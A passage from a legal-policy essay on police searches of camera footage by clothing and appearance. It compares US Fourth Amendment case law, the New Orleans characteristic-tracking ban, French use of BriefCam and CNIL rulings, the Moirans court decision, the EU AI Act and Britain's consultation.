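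Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor whose brief the Supreme Court cited in *Chatrie*, also raised the question in 2026 of whether Flock's cameras involve a search, according to Coin Center, a policy group that works on cryptocurrency and financial privacy. Coin Center does not report an answer. Kerr's earlier articles could support either answer. In 2011 he argued that courts tighten the rules when technology gives police much more power and loosen them when technology makes crimes harder to investigate, which he called equilibrium-adjustment. In 2012 he urged courts to reject the "mosaic theory", under which many observations that are each lawful can together become a search.

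The first idea would support limits on searchable archives, since police in 1990 could not find everyone in a city wearing a red shirt. But judges have no agreed way to measure the old balance of power or to decide how much protection would restore it. The second idea favors the police, because each act of filming a sidewalk is lawful. The main objection is that police could then assemble, in small lawful steps, the same complete record of someone's life that the Court protected in *Carpenter*.

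Coin Center itself divides the use of Flock into five actions and suggests that they may not all have the same constitutional answer. Each has a counterpart in video of people:

| Action with plate readers | Counterpart in video | Nearest decision |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing every car | Filming everyone on a street | *Schmidt*: not a search |
| Keeping the images for later queries | Keeping an index of people | *Schmidt*: not a search with Norfolk's cameras |
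| Alerting officers to a listed car | Alerting them to anyone who fits a description | *Ellison*: checking a visible plate is not a search |
| Querying for an unknown car by description | Querying for a red shirt | *Sturdivant*: not a search, but a close question |
| Reconstructing a car's movements | Following a person from camera to camera | *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case: a search if the record is complete enough |

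The decisions in the right-hand column all came before *Chatrie*. Police now have the most reason to get a warrant for the kind of search in the last row. In the Smollett investigation, for instance, detectives followed two men through more than 50 cameras for less than a day. Before June 2026, the short duration would have been a strong argument that this was not a search. Today, their better argument would be that the men were mostly on public streets.

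Courts also have to decide whether recording, indexing or querying the video counts as the search. Judge Calabrese noted in *Sturdivant* that if the query is the search, police would need a warrant for each query except in emergencies, and that courts and police have adapted to such requirements for other technologies without much difficulty. A warrant requirement for queries would be easier to apply than a ban on recording or indexing, but it would leave the archive in place.

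## Laws that address these searches directly

Few written laws mention search by appearance. New Orleans banned it outright in 2020, while France has applied older laws on personal data and criminal investigation to it. The European Union and Britain have focused on biometric technologies such as face recognition, and it is less clear how far their rules apply to a search for someone in a red shirt.

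### New Orleans's ban on "characteristic tracking"

In December 2020 the New Orleans City Council voted 6–1 to ban face recognition, predictive policing, devices that imitate cell towers, and "characteristic tracking". According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, the ordinance defines characteristic tracking as software capable of tracking people or objects by traits such as color, size, age, path, clothing, accessories, or a vehicle's make or model. The definition explicitly includes "BriefCam and similar software". The city had used BriefCam for years and said it had stopped in late 2019.

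This wording avoids the argument over whether clothing is biometric data, because the definition doesn't depend on that term. It also covers software based on what it can do, so an agency can't comply just by leaving a feature switched off. City officials may not obtain, possess, access or use such software, or use information derived from it.

The council dropped a proposed ban on license plate readers from the final version. But some plate readers let officers search by a car's make or model, which seems to meet the definition of characteristic tracking. If so, New Orleans officers are allowed to look up a plate but not to search for every dark SUV. The council may not have intended this result.

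The main weakness is an exception for outside evidence. The city may use the results of characteristic tracking if no official produced them, requested them or knew that someone was producing them. A detective can therefore accept a clip from a shop owner who happened to run a search. But the exception could let a private camera network run searches that the police may not run themselves.

Project NOLA, the nonprofit behind the city's live face recognition, has about 5,000 cameras and regularly sends crime footage to the police without a formal agreement, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*. Its network can also track clothing, as Agaro notes. If its staff searched for a robber's red shirt on their own initiative and sent the police the result, the police could argue that the exception applied. That argument would weaken each time this happened,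 because officials would know how the nonprofit was finding its clips.

The city's experience with face recognition suggests that police might stretch such an exception. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation* reports that officers received live face recognition alerts from Project NOLA from early 2023 until April 2025, although the law prohibited them. At least 34 arrests followed, and the department reported none of them to the council. The ACLU says the department dismissed a complaint about officers who had sent photos to Project NOLA because it did not consider such requests a "use" of face recognition. Police would find it harder to make this argument about a search for clothing, since the 2020 ordinance excludes evidence produced at the city's request.

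### Attempts to lift the ban

In February 2022, at Mayor LaToya Cantrell's request, the council took up an ordinance that would have reversed most of the bans, including the one on characteristic tracking (The Lens, *Mayor Cantrell moves to reverse bans on facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2022). Its sponsor, Eugene Green, withdrew it and returned in July with a narrower version, which passed 4–2. This version let police request face recognition in violent cases but kept the ban on characteristic tracking (Myers, *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*).

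Since 2022, New Orleans has restricted searches for clothing more tightly than searches for faces. Elsewhere, vendors market appearance search as the permitted alternative to face search.

In 2025 Green and fellow council member Oliver Thomas proposed to authorize both live face recognition and characteristic tracking. Police and partners such as Project NOLA would have had to report their scans, matches, arrests and accuracy to the council every quarter. According to *Stop Ordinance 35125*, an Action Network campaign letter against the proposal, the permitted grounds for using the technology included a valid arrest warrant, assistance with certain investigations, and "reasonable articulable suspicion". The letter objects that police could use the technology without a judge's oversight.

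Thomas withdrew the proposal in August 2025. A spokesperson told Axios that it needed "further study on impacts" and that a new state law on federal immigration enforcement raised legal questions. The 2020 ban on characteristic tracking therefore appears to remain in force.

The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* (2022), would require reasonable suspicion and written approval from a lieutenant or more senior officer. Staff would log who requested and approved each search, the crime, and the suspect's age, gender and race. In an emergency, officers could search for a missing person without prior approval.

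The draft forbids police to use face recognition for immigration enforcement or abortion investigations, and restricts its use at political rallies. None of these rules mentions characteristic tracking. An officer with grounds to suspect someone at a rally could therefore search the crowd for that person's jacket under weaker limits than would apply to a search for their face. The draft also prohibits characteristic tracking that would "rely on or capture personally identifiable features", yet its next paragraph requires staff to delete personally identifying data when they no longer need it.

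The New Orleans Police Department still listed the draft as open for public comment in December 2025. A department's manual can't override an ordinance, so the city council would have to change the law before police could follow the draft's rules.

### How French police used BriefCam

On November 14, 2023, the French investigative outlet Disclose reported that the national police had been using BriefCam illegally since 2015 and were actively using its face recognition. The Interior Ministry ordered an inspection, and the data-protection authority, CNIL, began its own investigation.

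The inspectors, Duthe and colleagues, reported in February 2024 that investigators had used the software far less than Disclose's account suggested. Only 57 licenses were working across the national police and the gendarmerie, a military force that polices mainly rural areas and small towns. Police units reported 177 uses between 2015 and 2023, and gendarmerie units reported 386 in 2022 and 2023 alone. Most of these figures come from officers' memories.

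The police had spent about €700,000 on BriefCam, or roughly €4,000 for each reported use. Seven of the 18 police services with the software had used it once or never, while one service in Toulouse accounted for 31% of all police uses. The inspectors blamed poor communication more than the product. Many detectives had never heard of it, nobody had arranged training, and some had to travel to another office to hand over their recordings.

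The inspectors still considered such software indispensable. After Mohamed Merah's terrorist attacks in 2012, one investigator, with help from forensic staff, took a year and a half to review 10,000 hours of video. After the riots of June 2023, gendarmes collected about 26,000 hours from a single town. The inspectors wrote that BriefCam had undeniably helped solve several cases, some of them serious.

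The more serious legal failure was that officers did not disclose their use of BriefCam. They thought of it as a "super video recorder" and did not ask a magistrate for permission to use it. They put the original footage in the case file but never mentioned the software that had helped them find it, so a defendant had no way to learn that police had searched by clothing or appearance. The inspectors thought a legal challenge unlikely because the files contained no trace of BriefCam.

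### The regulator's conditions

CNIL did not object to appearance search itself. Its *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024) distinguishes between live and recorded video. At the time, apart from purely statistical uses, police could analyze live video of public places only in a temporary experiment at large events. They could search recordings for a vehicle, object or person matching a description, but only within a criminal investigation.

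CNIL reached this conclusion by treating BriefCam as a *logiciel de rapprochement judiciaire*, a legal category of software that helps investigators connect pieces of evidence. By law, a magistrate must authorize the software for each case, and the case file must record the authorization and the use. Investigators must add a report when the case closes. They must delete any personal data the software has revealed after three years at the latest. Before anyone uses the software, the ministry must send CNIL a privacy risk assessment and a formal commitment to follow the rules.

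The ministry had sent neither in time. CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) found that the national police had filed their commitment eight years after they began using BriefCam. It gave the ministry two months to supply the missing documents for its video tools and to prevent officers from using face recognition.

The requirement for a magistrate's approval is weaker than an American warrant. In France, prosecutors are magistrates too, so the person who approves the search may be the one directing the investigation. Duthe and colleagues also note that when police are investigating an offense that has just happened, the law treats approval as given unless the prosecutor objects. If someone robbed a shop in Lyon at 2 p.m., police could search nearby recordings that afternoon without waiting for approval. This makes searches faster but removes the outside check from many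 of the cases in which police would want to search video.

The decision also shows that face searches can be hard to separate from appearance searches. The gendarmes who ran the one known face recognition search, part of an investigation of the 2023 riots, told CNIL that the feature worked more like an appearance search because a user could start it with a picture of someone's back. CNIL pointed to one of the ministry's own documents, which indicated that the gendarmes had used the feature to recognize a face, and ruled the search illegal.

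In June 2025, the French Interior Ministry answered a written question from the deputy Aurélien Saintoul, *Utilisation illégale du logiciel Briefcam par la police nationale*. It said that a small number of police units were using BriefCam and that the gendarmerie had not reinstalled it. The ministry is developing a replacement, Système V, with equivalent functions except for face recognition and plate reading, so investigators will still be able to search by appearance after they give up BriefCam.

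### Why towns have fewer powers than investigators

French law separates keeping public order, which is partly the job of mayors and municipal police, from investigating crimes, which national police and gendarmes do under a prosecutor or judge. Towns and groups of towns own most of the street cameras, so the officials who hold the recordings usually have no power to investigate, and investigators have to request the recordings formally.

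CNIL inspected eight towns that used video analysis and found three kinds of use. Some towns had software that looked for parking offenses or unusual gatherings, which the law generally forbids. Others counted pedestrians and bicycles, which is legal if the town informs the public. The third use was searching recordings to answer a request from investigators, which CNIL accepts if the software is necessary for a proper answer and the system is secure. Municipal officers may not start such a search themselves. CNIL sent formal notices to six of the eight towns and found no face recognition in any of them.

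This distinction makes sense because a criminal investigation concerns a particular offense and a magistrate supervises it. The investigation also produces a case file, which a defendant can challenge if police have recorded the search properly. Residents have none of these protections when a town searches its own cameras at will.

In practice, the two roles overlap. Duthe and colleagues learned that before requesting a recording, investigators sometimes ask a town's camera operators to check whether it contains anything useful. Operators may use the town's own search software to check. The inspectors were told that police skip this step in serious or sensitive cases. In other cases, an operator may search for a suspect before anyone has made a formal request.

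### The ruling against Moirans

Moirans, a town near Grenoble, installed BriefCam in 2019. At the time of CNIL's November 2023 inspection, the software was analyzing recordings from 38 cameras. Municipal police used it mainly to investigate illegal dumping and damage to public property, and to read license plates. Gendarmes also benefited from the software under an agreement with the state.

A resident and La Quadrature du Net asked the court to annul the mayor's decision to use BriefCam. The town replied that its use of the software processed no personal data, because the town had no license for face recognition and had not activated two of the three modules.

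The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025) rejected this defense on January 24, 2025. It held that pictures of people are personal data if they can be used to identify someone, however the town uses them. The module that Moirans used could filter people by sex, height, clothing and color, and could follow someone across several cameras by similar appearance. The court treated this filtering and tracking as a use of personal data separate from filming the street.

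The court reasoned that software that automatically analyzes all of a town's recordings can greatly increase the amount and precision of the information officials get from them. A public authority that uses it therefore needs a legitimate purpose and specific safeguards for privacy. Moirans had defined no purpose. It had also set no limits on the kinds of data, the area or the length of time involved, and had not told the public. The state's authorization of the town's cameras did not cover analysis by algorithm. The judges annulled the mayor's decision and ordered the town to stop using BriefCam immediately.

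This reasoning matters elsewhere because it doesn't depend on faces or biometric data. The court accepted that a search by clothing and general appearance can interfere with privacy enough to require its own rules. But this was a court of first instance, so other French courts may reach a different result.

### The dispute over what the court decided

CNIL had told the court that a town could use BriefCam to answer requests from investigators. According to La Quadrature du Net, the ruling "contradicts this position head-on" and makes the software illegal even in judicial investigations.

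The judgment stopped Moirans from using BriefCam for any purpose, including work for the gendarmerie. The stated reason was that the town had no defined purpose for the software and no safeguards, and another town could try to supply both. The judges wrote that they did not need to rule on the remaining arguments, so they left open whether appearance search uses biometric data and whether a town may ever run such searches for investigators.

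In *Observations à la suite du mémoire de la CNIL*, the group's lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, had asked the court to decide both points. European law defines biometric data as data that results from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics and allows that person to be uniquely identified. He argued that software uniquely identifies someone as soon as it distinguishes that person from everyone else, even if nobody learns a name, and that BriefCam's filters for sex, age, clothing and movement do this.

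If he is right, most current French practice is illegal. Police may process biometric data to identify people only when it is absolutely necessary, and CNIL itself says that no French law permits such identification in public places. His argument is more convincing for a search by example, which may compare people's build, than for a color filter, because the color of a shirt is not a characteristic of the wearer's body, even if only one person on the street is wearing that color.

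On the second point, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh maintained that a town may only hand over its recordings, because choosing the relevant images is part of investigating a crime, which towns have no power to do. CNIL's position is more practical, since a town can answer a narrow request without giving investigators days of footage of uninvolved people. But that position gives every town a reason to buy search software, which its staff could then use for other purposes.

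He also challenged the legal category on which CNIL relied. The law describes software that compares information about offenders' methods, and a search for a blue coat has little to do with a method. The government's own inspectors admitted that a strict reading of the law might exclude BriefCam, because it doesn't cross-reference data from different sources. They preferred a broader reading, in which finding useful images counts as making use of such information. CNIL accepted that video analysis could fall within the category, but asked the ministry to amend the relevant decree to mention it explicitly.

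### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two sets of rules that come close to covering appearance search. The first covers "post-remote biometric identification", the identification of people in recorded material by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Police who use such a system to look for a particular suspect must request approval from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They can make the request up to 48 hours after they start. They don't need approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time on the basis of objective facts directly linked to the offense. The Act forbids police to use these systems in an untargeted way, with no link to an offense, a threat of one, or a search for a missing person.

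A search for a red shirt almost certainly falls outside these rules, because it uses no biometric data and doesn't establish who is wearing the shirt. Query by example is harder to classify. The Act's preamble lists body shape, posture and gait among the features that can be used for biometric identification, and an embedding of a whole figure may reflect all three. A vendor could argue that an index of unnamed passers-by cannot establish anyone's identity, but this argument is weaker when police already know who is in the picture and want to know where else that person went.

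The Act's second set of rules bans systems that use individuals' biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. But the ban does not cover labeling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorizing biometric data for law enforcement. Police could argue that a skin-tone filter is permitted filtering, though opponents could respond that its purpose is to infer race.

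Sex and age are not on the banned list, so the Act does not ban filters for men, women and children. If such filters rely on biometric data, they may count as "high-risk", which would require developers to manage risks, test accuracy and provide for human oversight. The ban also seems not to cover some of the searches that critics fear most, such as those for headscarves or campaign T-shirts, which can reveal religion or politics but rely on clothing rather than biometric data.

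The ban on inferring sensitive traits has applied since February 2, 2025. The high-risk duties, including the approval rule for biometric searches of recordings, were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Under the original timetable, public authorities already had until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply, unless the design of those systems changed significantly. A police force that had such software before August 2026 may therefore have several years before it must comply with these duties.

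Clothing searches that fall outside the AI Act still come under other EU law. The Grenoble court relied on a 2016 directive on police use of personal data, which covers any information about an identifiable person. The directive requires police to have a specific, legitimate purpose and to process no more data than that purpose justifies. These principles are general and set no specific limit on how many cameras or days a search may cover.

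### Britain's consultation

Britain may regulate appearance search more directly. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework for police use of biometrics, face recognition and similar technologies. One question was whether the framework should cover technology that can identify a person's clothing or belongings, or a vehicle they use. If the government decides to include it, a single law could apply to searches for faces and for red backpacks, and police would gain less by switching from one to the other.

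The consultation closed in February 2026, and no law based on it seems to be in force yet. Police still rely on their general powers, within the limits of data-protection and human-rights law. The Court of Appeal enforced those limits in 2020, when it ruled in a case brought by Edward Bridges that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. A force that bought appearance search without writing down any limits on its use would be open to a similar objection, although the case did not concern clothing or recorded video.

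| Jurisdiction | What the rules cover | Who must approve a search | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Software that can track people or objects by clothing, vehicle model or other traits | Nobody can, because the city bans it | Police may use results that a private network sends without the city's request or knowledge |
| France, criminal investigators | Searches of recorded video by appearance | A prosecutor or investigating judge, case by case | Approval is automatic for very recent offenses unless the prosecutor objects |
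| France, towns | Searches of recorded video to answer a judicial request, in CNIL's view | The investigator or magistrate who makes the request | Operators may search informally beforehand, and no court has settled whether towns may search at all |
| European Union, AI Act | Biometric identification in recordings, and sorting by sensitive traits | A judge or reviewable authority for targeted biometric searches, once the duty applies | Searches by clothing probably fall outside |
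| Britain | Personal data in general, with stricter rules for biometric data | No outside approval specific to appearance search | The proposed framework is not yet law |
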